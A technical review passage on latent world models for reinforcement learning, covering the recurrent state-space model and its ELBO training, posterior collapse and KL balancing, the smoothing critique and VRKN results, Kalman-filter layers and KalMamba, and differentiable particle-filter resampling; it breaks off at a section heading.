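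The loss does not distinguish irrelevant unpredictable details from those that matter. For example, it is hard to predict which side of the obstacle the robot will pass on, so the loss also encourages the encoder to discard that information. A frozen encoder, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, cannot learn to discard anything, so any ambiguity left in its representation reaches the predictor.

A second argument for point prediction is that it takes less computation, because the planner simulates fewer futures. A planner that compares 300 plans needs 300 simulated futures with a point predictor and 9,000 if it draws 30 samples for each plan. Branches add much less computation than samples. Song and colleagues measured 2.89 milliseconds per batch for their six-branch model and 2.41 for the single-output one. LeWorldModel, a point predictor with 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and plans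 up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders, but little of that speed comes from being deterministic. Maes and colleagues attribute it to using about 200 times fewer tokens per observation than DINO-WM, which also predicts a single point.

The planners also replan. LeWorldModel's planner executes only the first few actions of a plan, then takes a new observation and plans again, which corrects a wrong prediction before it has done much damage. This works when a mistake is reversible, but it helps little once a robot has driven into the obstacle.

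Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, a point predictor, on pushing a block, moving a cube with a robot arm, navigating between two rooms and steering a two-jointed arm. In such tasks the current view and the action largely determine the next state, so predicting a single point loses little. The model's competitive results there are not evidence of how it would perform when several futures are possible. Feng and colleagues accept that deterministic JEPAs succeed when the robot can see everything relevant, but point out that a robot opening a drawer cannot determine its contents from what it has seen so far.

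## The recurrent state-space model: learning the dynamics and the filter together

After a robot opens a drawer, looks inside and closes it, its latent state should still represent the contents, even though the next image shows only the front of the drawer. A Bayes filter can retain this information if it has a transition model. Ordinary regression can't learn that model, because recordings contain images and actions but never the hidden states. Inferring those states would require a filter, which itself needs the transition model.

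The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) avoids this circularity by training a transition model and an approximate filter together. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. The Dreamer agents later used it, and new world models still use it in 2026.

### Memory, prior and posterior

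The latent state of an RSSM has two parts. The memory $h$ is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same $h$. The stochastic state $z$ is a random draw from a distribution that the model outputs. In PlaNet, $h$ has 200 numbers and $z$ has 30. One time step consists of three operations:

$$\text{memory:}\quad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{prior:}\quad \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{posterior:}\quad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

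The function $f$ is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that at each step keeps some of its stored numbers and overwrites others. The prior network predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone, while the posterior network also receives an encoding of the current image. A decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and another network predicts the reward.

The robot passes an obstacle on the right 70 per cent of the time. If $z$ can represent the two routes as separate values, a good prior gives 0.7 to the right and 0.3 to the left before the next image arrives. If the image then shows the robot on the left, the posterior gives nearly all its probability to the left. The model draws $z_t$ = left, and $f$ writes this into the memory at the next step.

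The model uses the posterior when it has images, either from the agent's current interaction or from a training recording. When it predicts the outcome of a plan, it has no images, so it draws $z$ from the prior at every step and feeds each draw back into $f$.

### How close this is to a Bayes filter

Computing $h_t$ and then the prior corresponds to the predict step, and applying the posterior network corresponds to the update step, though both differ from the exact versions.

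The posterior network maps $h_t$ and $o_t$ directly to a distribution, which need not be the normalized product of prior and likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. The decoder defines a likelihood, but the filter never evaluates it. The update therefore takes a single pass through a network, but the model has to learn from examples how much weight to give a blurred image. A Kalman filter with the right noise variance lowers its gain by formula.

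The exact predict step sums over previous states, but an RSSM computes $h_t$ from one sampled $z_{t-1}$, so it resembles a particle filter with a single particle and no reweighting. If the posterior gives two values probabilities of 85 and 15 per cent and the less likely one is sampled, the model continues from that value and drops the more likely one. The next image can correct $z_t$, but the posterior never directly corrects $h_t$. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) changes the deterministic update but keeps this arrangement. Dreamer also follows a single sampled trajectory in imagination, despite having learned a whole distribution. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) criticizes this and proposes exploring many latent states in parallel.

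Sampling is less harmful if $z$ encodes something other than the hidden state. In the tiger problem, $z$ could store the sound the agent just heard, and the memory could store how many more sounds have come from one side than the other, which determines the belief. The model would then lose nothing by sampling. After one sound from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, but the correct prior probability that the next sound comes from the left is 0.745. The width of an RSSM's prior therefore measures how unpredictable the next $z$ is, which need not match the uncertainty about the hidden state. Training determines what $z$ encodes.

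*Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer agent, assumes that the pair $(h, z)$ is Markovian and treats imagination as a fully observed decision process. The policy receives a sampled state instead of a belief, which leaves open whether it learns to gather information before acting, for example by listening before it opens a door.

### The training objective

Training should raise the probability that the model gives to the recorded observations. Computing that probability means integrating over every sequence of latent states that could have produced them:

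$$\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \log \int \prod_t p(z_t \mid h_t)\, p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\; dz_{1:T}$$

With neural networks inside, the integral is intractable. But most latent sequences could not have produced the recording, and the posterior network can propose the ones that could. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over its proposals:

$$\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_q \left[ \prod_t \frac{p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\; p(z_t \mid h_t)}{q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)} \right]$$

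The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \;\ge\; \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big] \Big)$$

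This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, where "evidence" means the probability of the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder, given the sampled state, assigns a high probability to the image that the agent received. PlaNet's decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so raising this term means reducing the squared pixel error. The reward adds a term of the same form. The KL term penalizes how far the image moved the posterior from the prior.

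The tiger problem has only two hidden states, so we can check the bound by hand. The agent starts with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left, listens once and hears the tiger there. The model assigned that sound a probability of 0.5, so the bound cannot exceed ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693.

| Posterior probability of "left" | Reconstruction | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.030 | 0 | −1.030 |
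| 0.85 | −0.423 | 0.270 | −0.693 |
| 1.00 | −0.163 | 0.693 | −0.856 |

The bound is highest at the correct belief, 0.85. Ignoring the sound makes the reconstruction too poor, and certainty makes the KL term too large. Maximising the bound pushes the posterior network towards Bayes' rule, so nobody has to program the rule in. The same bound trains the prior, the decoder and the memory. Li and colleagues describe this combination of a reconstruction term, a KL term and a one-step filtering posterior as the common training recipe of modern world models.

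The KL term trains the prior to predict only one step ahead, but the agent uses it to predict many steps ahead. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues also tried training multi-step predictions against the posterior, a method they named latent overshooting. It helped other latent models but slightly lowered the RSSM's scores, and the final agent does not use it.

### Posterior collapse, free bits and KL balancing

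The posterior network can easily minimize the KL term by ignoring the image and copying the prior, which makes the divergence zero, as in the first row of the table. Researchers call this posterior collapse. The reconstruction term discourages it, but only weakly at the start of training, when the decoder cannot yet use $z$. The prior and posterior can also agree on a code that is trivial to predict and contains almost no information about the image.

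The usual protection is free bits, which puts a floor under the KL loss. PlaNet's floor is 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) uses a floor of 1 nat, $\max(1, \text{KL})$. Below the floor the loss is constant and has no gradient, so the posterior network can take in up to that much information from each image without penalty. A single sound in the tiger problem carries 0.27 nats and would not be penalized.

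The floor can distort the prior, whose only training signal is the KL term. Suppose that a scene is perfectly predictable except for a door, which is open 90 per cent of the time, and that the image shows whether it is open. If the prior gives the open door a probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln p$ when the door is open and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is shut. With a floor of 1 nat, a prior of 0.5 gives a loss of exactly 1 in both cases. The correct prior of 0.9 gives a loss of 1 when the door is open and 2.30 when it is shut, which averages 1.13. Any probability between 0.37 and 0.63 gives a lower loss than the true frequency. The distortion disappears once other unpredictable details contribute at least 1 nat of divergence by themselves, as they will in a busy image, so it matters most in quiet scenes with one important unknown.

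World models differ in where they apply the floor. Dreamer applies it after summing over all the variables in $z$, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026). *DSWM* (2026), a world model for repositioning drones that serve as mobile-phone base stations, clips each dimension separately. It identifies posterior collapse as the main threat to stability in its training runs.

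KL balancing deals with a different conflict. The KL term trains the prior to predict the posterior, and it also pulls the posterior towards the prior. Early in training the prior is poor, and pulling the posterior towards it throws away information for no good reason. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, split the term in their agent DreamerV2:

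$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = 0.8\;\text{KL}\big(\text{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big) + 0.2\;\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{sg}(p)\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat its argument as a constant. Both divergences have the same value, so the value of the loss is unchanged, but training pulls the prior towards the posterior four times as strongly as it pulls the posterior towards the prior. DreamerV3 widens the ratio to ten to one, with a weight of 1 for training the prior and 0.1 for training the posterior, and sets a minimum value for each part separately.

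These weights don't suit every model. *DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robot arms that follow instructions in words, doubles the number of variables in $z$ from 32 to 64. The KL sums over all of them, so the old coefficients regularize the posterior about twice as strongly, and the larger latent was more prone to collapse. To counter this, DreamFormer adds a bonus for high posterior entropy and a schedule that begins with about ten times as much weight on the prior as on the posterior and settles at DreamerV2's ratio of four to one.

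### What PlaNet's ablation found

The RSSM's split state originated in an experiment in the PlaNet paper. Hafner and colleagues trained three world models from images on six simulated control tasks and used the same planner with each. One model had only the deterministic memory, one had only the stochastic state, and one had both.

The combined model did best on all six tasks. Without the deterministic part, the agent had trouble remembering information over several steps, because everything it remembered had to pass through a new random sample at every step. In principle the network could learn zero variance for the numbers it needs to keep, but training may not find that solution. Without the stochastic part, the agent did not learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the tasks look random to an agent that can't fully see the initial state, and that noise in the model may add a safety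 margin to plans. A deterministic model also makes it easy for the planner to exploit small errors in the model.

With the combined model, PlaNet scored 662 at making a two-legged cheetah run after 1,000 episodes. D4PG, a strong agent that learns without a world model, scored 524 after 100,000 episodes, and the same kind of planner given the true simulator scored 656. These results made the design influential. The ablation does not generalise far, though, because TD-MPC2 and other recent agents plan with point predictors and learn well. The failure of the deterministic version is therefore specific to that model and planner. The case against the purely stochastic version has also weakened, as explained below.

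### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

PlaNet searched for a new plan at every step. The first Dreamer kept the world model and replaced the search with a policy trained on imagined trajectories. DreamerV2 changed the latent state from a Gaussian to the grid of 32 categorical variables that the Dreamer agents now use. Sampling a category is not differentiable, so training uses the gradient of the probabilities instead, a method called the straight-through estimator. DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level scores on the Atari benchmark of 55 games by learning entirely inside a separately trained world model.

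DreamerV3 used one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Earlier versions of Dreamer sometimes had spikes in the KL loss, which happen when the prior gives almost no probability to a value that then occurs. Hafner and colleagues prevented these in DreamerV3 by mixing 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable. With 32 values per variable, no value can have a probability below about 1 in 3,200, so the model can never rule a value out or be certain of one. Even when the network puts all its probability on one value, each variable has a nearly 1 per cent chance of taking a different value, and about 27 per cent of sampled states contain at least one such value.

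Dreamer 4 has since moved to flow matching, but the older design is still in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, from November 2026, trains with DreamerV3's two floored KL terms. In every version from PlaNet to DreamerV3, the posterior at each step depends on the memory and the current image, and later images never revise it.

### Hamsters that turn into cats

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that inferring latent states without later observations damages the transition model. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is the divergence between the posterior network's distribution over latent sequences and the smoothing distribution, which is the correct distribution given the entire recording. Because the posterior network never receives later observations, the gap remains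 even in a linear system with Gaussian noise, where Kalman smoothing would eliminate it.

Because the bound also trains the transition model, an open gap has a systematic effect on that model, beyond any loss of training efficiency. The KL term at step $t$ starts from a $z_{t-1}$ drawn from the filtered belief. If $o_t$ then shows that this state was wrong, the filter can't revise it, so the transition model has to account for the move from the wrong earlier state to the right later one.

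Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a person who holds a box and tells you there is a hamster inside. People are usually honest, so you believe it, but then the box opens and a cat jumps out. You would conclude that the person lied, but under the RSSM's assumptions you can't revise your earlier belief, so you conclude that hamsters can turn into cats.

Suppose that one person in twenty lies, so the correct probability of a hamster after hearing the claim is 0.95. The filter draws a hamster in 95 per cent of cases, and a cat later comes out of 5 per cent of those boxes. The transition model therefore learns that a hamster becomes a cat with probability 0.05. Smoothing revises the earlier state to a cat once the cat appears, so the learned probability is zero. Filtering has made the model treat uncertainty about the present state as aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the world itself.

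Becker and Neumann tested this on a simulated four-dimensional linear system with known parameters, which oscillates and slowly dies down. The transition noise had variance 0.01 and the observation noise 0.025. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and learned only the transition matrix and a single transition variance, fixing everything else at its true value. Training with the smoothing objective recovered the variance of 0.01. Training with the RSSM objective gave a much larger variance and a transition matrix with about ten times the error. The inferred states were also less accurate than with smoothing, and less accurate even than those from an ordinary Kalman filter that uses the true model. To check that the objective was responsible, they ran smoothing both in closed form and with a neural network, and the results were the same.

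The experiment isolates the effect, but both it and the derivation leave out the memory $h$. With a memory, the model can avoid the effect by letting $z$ store the person's claim instead of the animal, and letting $h$ carry the history from which the prior predicts what will come out of the box. The transition "claimed hamster, then cat" really does occur 5 per cent of the time. How much trained RSSMs do this is an empirical question, and Becker and Neumann did not measure the transition variance of a full RSSM agent.

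### Why the error might help

RSSMs succeed even though they seem to learn worse transition models than they could. Becker and Neumann's explanation is that the overstated randomness acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. A world model is trained to make recorded data probable but judged by the agent's reward, a discrepancy known as objective mismatch. The agent also keeps reaching situations that the data do not cover, where an overconfident model can steer it away from good actions. Many model-based agents guard against this by estimating epistemic uncertainty. In their account, the RSSM gets similar protection by accident, because its transition model spreads probability over unlikely events.

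If this account is right, fixing the inference alone should hurt performance. Becker and Neumann tested this by adding a GRU that runs backwards over each recording and gives the encoder a summary of what comes later. They also tried adding epistemic uncertainty through Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switched off 10 per cent of the network's units so that repeated predictions would differ where the model was unsure.

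The variational recurrent Kalman network (VRKN) was built to replace the RSSM. Its belief is a Gaussian over a latent vector of 230 numbers, the same total as the RSSM's 200 deterministic and 30 stochastic ones, with no separate deterministic memory. The encoder turns each image into a latent reading and a noise variance for each dimension. When an image hides the relevant object, the variance should be large in the affected dimensions, which pushes their Kalman gain towards zero. A network takes the current mean and the action and outputs a locally linear transition, so the model can push the whole Gaussian forward without sampling. Smoothing uses the standard backward equations, which reuse quantities from the forward pass and add no parameters. The VRKN trains on smoothed beliefs and acts on filtered ones. Monte Carlo dropout in the transition network provides the epistemic uncertainty.

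They ran all the variants inside Dreamer agents on eight standard simulated control tasks, where an episode's reward can reach 1,000. Averaging the mean final rewards over the eight tasks gives:

| World model | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 695 | 692 |
| RSSM with backward GRU | 578 | 603 |
| VRKN | 524 | 715 |

Correct inference without a substitute regulariser did worse in both designs. Adding dropout to the VRKN recovered all of the lost performance, while adding it to the original RSSM changed nothing, as expected if the RSSM was already regularised by something else. These results fit the explanation but don't settle it. The backward GRU has no future input when the agent acts, which could lower its scores for reasons unrelated to regularisation, and Becker and Neumann think it complicates the model in the wrong place. They did not run a direct test, which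 would add surplus transition noise to the VRKN without dropout and check whether the reward recovered.

The VRKN result also changes the interpretation of PlaNet's ablation, because a model with a purely stochastic state can match the RSSM if its inference is better. Becker and Neumann also tested whether the original stochastic model had failed because its state was too small, but enlarging the state from 30 to 230 numbers brought no significant improvement.

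### Occlusion, missing images and sensor fusion

The standard tasks are almost deterministic, so misjudging randomness costs little there. Becker and Neumann modified four of them to make it cost more. In the occlusion tests, either discs drifted over the image or walls between half and all of the image's width slid across it. In the missing-image tests, the agent received only every fourth to eighth image. The fusion tests added readings of part of the robot's own state, such as joint angles, at every step. The occlusion tests, and half of the others, also had random noise on the actions. The averages over the four tasks are:

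| Condition | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|
| Disc occlusion, noisy actions | 510 | 557 |
| Wall occlusion, noisy actions | 685 | 752 |
| Missing images | 397 | 543 |
| Missing images, noisy actions | 295 | 497 |
| Sensor fusion | 637 | 738 |
| Sensor fusion, noisy actions | 487 | 653 |

The VRKN scores higher in every row, by about 10 per cent under occlusion and nearly 70 per cent when images are missing and the actions are noisy. This fits the theory. During a gap, the belief drifts away from the true state, and when an image arrives, the RSSM must attribute the entire discrepancy to the last transition, whereas smoothing can spread it over all the steps since the previous image. The advantage is less consistent on individual tasks. When the task was to make a figure walk behind drifting discs, the RSSM scored 565 and the VRKN 540, a difference within the error bars.

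The VRKN does better than the RSSM on missing images even when it doesn't use the Kalman filter's ability to skip the update. Becker and Neumann gave another VRKN the same input as the RSSM, a default value and a flag that marks the image as missing. It did as well as the version that skips the update, or slightly better (581 and 536 in the two conditions). The comparison still can't separate the effect of smoothing from the effects of the VRKN's other differences from the RSSM, which include its explicit observation noise and its dropout.

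The reconstructed images illustrate the difference more vividly, though less precisely. At the start of one recording, neither the ball nor the cup that should catch it was visible. The VRKN's reconstruction hardly changed from step to step, while the RSSM's showed moving objects, though nothing in the recorded images indicated movement.

### What later work adds

All these comparisons used the Gaussian RSSM of PlaNet and the first Dreamer, with a floor of 3 nats and no KL balancing. Categorical latents, the balanced loss and the 1 per cent uniform mixture all change how the prior learns its spread, and the first two were already in DreamerV2 when Becker and Neumann published. *KalMamba* (2024) repeats their criticism that the RSSM's bound is not tight and its uncertainty estimates suffer. It combines the VRKN's objective with a faster sequence model, and is one of several designs that put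 Kalman updates inside a learned latent space. Nobody seems to have published a direct retest on DreamerV3 in 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent evidence on what the transition model loses comes from *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026). Kwon, Delavari and colleagues trained an RSSM on expert driving in a simulator, along with a small classifier that predicts from the latent state whether an obstacle is ahead. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. Without access to the obstacles' true coordinates, the planner avoided none of them. Ensemble disagreement, a common warning signal, stayed at chance level. *Biased Dreams* (2026) examines such failures of ensemble uncertainty in the same family of models.

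A transition model that overstates randomness would blur an obstacle in this way, because each step adds noise that no image corrects. Kwon and colleagues did not test that cause, and they trained their classifier only on posterior states, so part of the decline may come from applying it to imagined ones. They also trained only one model. Their result does show that a network can filter well but predict poorly, which might seem unlikely because the filter and the predictor share a training objective.

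The reconstruction term may also be at fault, because it scores pixels regardless of their importance to the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, tested RSSMs on pushing an object that may be hidden behind a screen. An RSSM trained mainly on reconstruction succeeded in 47.8 per cent of episodes, and one that also predicted rewards and values succeeded in 55.6 per cent. Their own model, which succeeded in 74.6 per cent, adds a loss that keeps imagined futures apart when different actions lead to different outcomes, even if the images look alike. The comparison is not quite even, because the extra loss used outcome labels from the simulator's hidden state during training. But reward prediction needs no such labels, and the gain from it alone suggests that an RSSM trained to reproduce images can omit a hidden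 object from its latent state even when the task depends on that object.

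## Kalman and particle updates inside learned models

In an RSSM, a posterior network learns from examples how far each image should change the belief. Other designs compute that change with Bayes' rule, using the predict and update steps of a classical filter. They train networks to supply the transition model and a measure of how well each possible state fits the new observation.

### Kalman updates in a learned space

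A Kalman filter can't use camera images directly, because an image is not a linear function of a robot's position. Models such as the VRKN therefore use an encoder to turn each observation into a latent reading $w_t$ with a noise variance $V_t$ for each dimension. They are trained so that the latent state changes linearly and each reading is the latent state plus Gaussian noise. The Kalman update is exact within that latent model, but the belief can still be wrong about the world if the encoder's variances or the learned dynamics are wrong.

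Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, turned the idea into a single network layer for agents that learn from rewards alone, without a world model. The matrices in a Kalman filter layer are diagonal, so each latent dimension has its own one-dimensional filter:

$$\bar m = a\,m + b\,u_t, \qquad \bar P = a^2 P + W$$

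$$K = \frac{\bar P}{\bar P + V_t}, \qquad m' = \bar m + K(w_t - \bar m), \qquad P' = (1-K)\,\bar P$$

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $W$ are learned constants. The layer recomputes the input $u_t$, the reading $w_t$ and the variance $V_t$ at every step.

Letting $V_t$ depend on the observation allows the filter to discount implausible readings, which a classical filter with a fixed noise variance cannot do. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the prior was $N(0, 4)$ and the sensor's noise variance was always 1, so a reading of 20 moved the mean to 16. A network can learn to give such a reading a variance of, say, 96. The gain is then 4/100, so the mean moves only to 0.8 and the variance falls only to 3.84.

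*KalMamba* uses the same update in a full world model. Its dynamics come from Mamba, a sequence model designed to process long inputs quickly. Mamba takes past observations and actions as input and outputs a separate linear transition and noise variance for each step. Mamba could carry all the information about the past by itself, which would make the filter redundant, so a penalty keeps Mamba's summary of the past close to the filter's mean.

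### Filtering a whole sequence at once

A recurrent network processes a recording one step at a time, which is slow when the recordings are long. Linear models allow a shortcut. Suppose the state follows $x_t = a_t x_{t-1} + c_t$. Two steps in a row collapse into one step of the same form:

$$x_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,x_0 + (a_2 c_1 + c_2)$$

Merging steps is associative, meaning that how they are grouped does not change the result. A graphics processor can therefore merge steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 at the same time, then merge the pairs, and so on. Eight steps take three rounds, and 256 take eight. A second sweep of similar length completes the procedure, called a parallel scan, by computing the result at every intermediate step.

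A Kalman filter is harder to collapse because each gain depends on the variance before it. A summary of several steps has to contain both the belief about the last state for any given starting state and what the readings in those steps imply about the starting state. Simo Särkkä and Ángel García-Fernández worked out how to combine such summaries associatively, and both designs use their method.

The scan works only if every transition is known before filtering begins. The VRKN cannot use it because it linearizes its dynamics around the previous step's filtered mean. Luis and colleagues meet the condition by using constant matrices, and KalMamba meets it by computing all its matrices with Mamba before filtering.

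KalMamba trains much faster than the VRKN on long sequences. On a noisy walking task with training sequences of 256 steps, the VRKN completed only 650,000 of its million environment steps in 24 hours on one Nvidia H100. KalMamba's training time hardly rose when the sequences were lengthened from 32 to 256 steps. Its reward also improved slightly, while the rewards of the RSSM and the VRKN fell.

### Where tracking the variance helped

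Luis and colleagues isolated the effect of filtering by comparing their layer with the same linear layer without the update step. They also tested a GRU, Mamba and a transformer inside the same agent.

The clearest gain came in a task much like the tiger problem. A hidden number lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the agent has to decide whether it is above or below zero. At each step the agent can give up some reward for another noisy sample or commit to an answer. The agent with the Kalman layer had the highest return among agents with memory, and it matched an agent that received the exact Bayesian mean and standard deviation. It did so by requesting more samples before it answered. When the noise was greater than any in training, it still did better than the other agents with memory but worse than the agent with the exact posterior.

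The second test added Gaussian noise to the observations in nine simulated control tasks. Only the Kalman layer performed significantly better than the plain linear layer, and it was the best or close to the best in five tasks. Filtering hurt performance on a four-legged walking task. Luis and colleagues suspect that the task's larger observation, about four times the size of the one in a two-legged task, needs more tuning.

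Results on twelve memory puzzles were mixed. In one that requires the agent to recall the first item it saw, the GRU and the transformer scored a perfect 1.00 and the Kalman layer scored 0.73. That task has no noise to filter, so tracking a variance doesn't help. Yet in an easy version of Minesweeper, which also has no sensor noise, the Kalman layer scored 0.82 and the plain layer −0.31. Luis and colleagues think the Kalman layer did better there because its separate reading and noise signals make it more flexible. That flexibility may also explain some of its advantage elsewhere.

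KalMamba's results repeat the pattern Becker and Neumann found with the VRKN. On four control tasks with clean images, KalMamba was slightly worse than the RSSM and the VRKN. With noise on the actions and low-dimensional sensor readings, it clearly beat the RSSM and almost matched the VRKN.

Neither design gives the variance to the policy. When Luis and colleagues did so, their agent did worse in the noisy control tasks. The variance instead affects the gain, which sets how far each reading moves the latent state. The agent in the sampling task could still tell when to stop sampling, probably because the latent mean itself encodes confidence, much as the count of sounds does in the tiger problem. In a version with only two latent dimensions, the agent kept sampling while its latent state was in one region, and the state left that region as evidence accumulated.

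### Particles with learned proposals and likelihoods

A Kalman layer's belief is a single Gaussian in latent space, so it has only one peak. A nonlinear decoder can still produce predictions with several peaks, for example by mapping negative values of one latent dimension to the fourth floor of a building and positive values to the seventh. But the latent dynamics remain linear, and one Gaussian has to cover both floors. A particle filter can represent several peaks in latent space and use nonlinear dynamics.

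A learned particle filter can have three networks: a transition model, a likelihood and a proposal. The proposal $q$ decides where to put the new particles and, unlike the transition model, it takes the new observation into account. The weight of each particle corrects for the difference:

$$w_t^{(i)} \propto \frac{p(s_t^{(i)} \mid s_{t-1}^{(i)}, a_{t-1})\; p(o_t \mid s_t^{(i)})}{q(s_t^{(i)} \mid s_{t-1}^{(i)}, a_{t-1}, o_t)}$$

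Suppose the transition model spreads the next position around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.1 reads 2. Only about 5 per cent of particles drawn from the transition model land within 0.2 of the reading. A filter with 25 particles would have about one in that range, whereas a good proposal would put nearly all of them there. According to *DiffPF* (2025), a filter that draws its particles from a conditional diffusion model, many learned filters reuse the transition model as the proposal. Often they also compute each new particle deterministically, so copies of a particle stay identical.

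Particle degeneracy occurs when a few particles hold most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, so they describe the belief about as well as two equally weighted particles would. Degeneracy gets worse over time because each particle's weight is multiplied at every step by how well it fits the new observation. If one of four particles fits each observation twice as well as the others, its weight after ten steps is 0.997 and the effective sample size is 1.01. Resampling at that point would almost always yield four copies of the same particle.

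With image observations, particle weights degenerate almost immediately. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The obvious likelihood, a Gaussian around the decoded image, treats their errors as independent and adds up the squared errors. Suppose two particles have decoded images with average squared errors of 0.010 and 0.011, a difference too small to see. With a pixel noise variance of 0.01, their log-likelihoods differ by 12,288 × 0.001/0.02, or about 614, so the better particle is about $10^{267}$ times as likely. Even with a noise variance of 1, it is about 470 times as likely. The errors are far from independent, because one slightly wrong brightness affects thousands of pixels, so the filter counts a single small mistake thousands of times. It also has to decode one image per particle at every step.

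Most designs therefore avoid the pixel likelihood. Particle filter networks (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2018), which located a robot on a floor plan from camera images, trained a network to output each particle's weight directly. Deep variational reinforcement learning (Igl et al., 2018), however, kept the decoder's likelihood. It trained a particle filter, a world model and a policy together, and a recurrent network combined the particles into a single vector for the policy. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, though agents such as PF-MCTQ still plan from particles. KalMamba also avoids the pixel likelihood, because its encoder outputs a latent observation with a variance and the decoder is needed only for training.

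### Why resampling blocks gradients

Training a particle filter end to end requires computing how a small change in a network's parameters would change the final loss, and resampling interrupts this computation. *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (Cumlin and Chatterjee, 2026) illustrates the usual resampling method with three particles of weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The running totals of these weights, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per particle. The filter places three evenly spaced points in this range, for example at 0.05, 0.38 and 0.72, and copies the particle whose interval contains each point. This produces one copy of the first particle, two of the second and none of the third.

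If training changes the second weight from 0.70 to 0.71, the same particles survive and the result does not change, so the gradient through the selection is zero. A larger change can move a point across a boundary, which makes the result jump.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the selection and let gradients flow only through the surviving particles, which takes little computation but gives biased gradients. The score-function estimator accounts for the selection correctly on average, but its estimates can be very noisy. Soft resampling draws from a blend of the weights and a uniform distribution, then corrects the new weights. With an equal blend, the three particles have selection probabilities of 0.22, 0.52 and 0.27. The corrected weights depend smoothly on the old ones, so some gradient gets through, but more draws are wasted on low-weight particles. Optimal-transport resampling moves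 the weighted particles onto an equally weighted set with the least total movement, making each new particle a weighted average of old ones. It is computed iteratively, and each iteration takes time proportional to the square of the number of particles.

Cumlin and Chatterjee also average particles, but without the iterations. They keep the evenly spaced points and replace each sharp boundary with a sigmoid of width $\tau$. At their default of $\tau = 0.1$, the point at 0.38 gives a new particle that is about 95 per cent the second old particle, 4 per cent the first and 1 per cent the third. Their method trains more than twice as fast as optimal transport.

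Averaging particles has the same problem as point prediction, though, because blending a particle on the fourth floor with one on the seventh gives a particle on neither. Cumlin and Chatterjee reduce this problem by sorting the particles along a curve that keeps nearby states together, so that most blending is between neighbours. They use ordinary resampling at test time, so they blend particles only during training.

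The methods were tested on a four-dimensional linear system with Gaussian noise, where the Kalman filter gives the correct belief. Each particle filter had 25 particles and had to learn the transition matrix.

| Resampling during training | Divergence from the correct belief | Error in the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, selection ignored | 8.64 | 0.035 |
| Soft | 9.72 | 0.025 |
| Optimal transport | 12.55 | 0.022 |
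| Sigmoid | 12.30 | 0.019 |

Ordinary resampling tracked the belief best during training but learned the worst transition matrix. The sigmoid version learned the best matrix, even though it tracked the belief much worse. Its gradients contain information about which particles should have survived. But the better matrix did not improve tracking in this test. With 1,000 particles and ordinary resampling after training, both learned models had nearly the same state-estimation error (−11.34 and −11.33 decibels).

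*PyDPF* (Brady, Cox and colleagues, 2025) is a software package that collects several differentiable particle filters published from 2018 to 2023. *Diffusion differentiable resampling* (2025) uses a diffusion model for the resampling step and outperformed earlier methods at filtering and at estimating model parameters, though its gradients can be sensitive to the choice of numerical solver. According to *DiffPF*, degeneracy can persist even with soft or optimal-transport resampling.

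### Drawing the belief from a generative model

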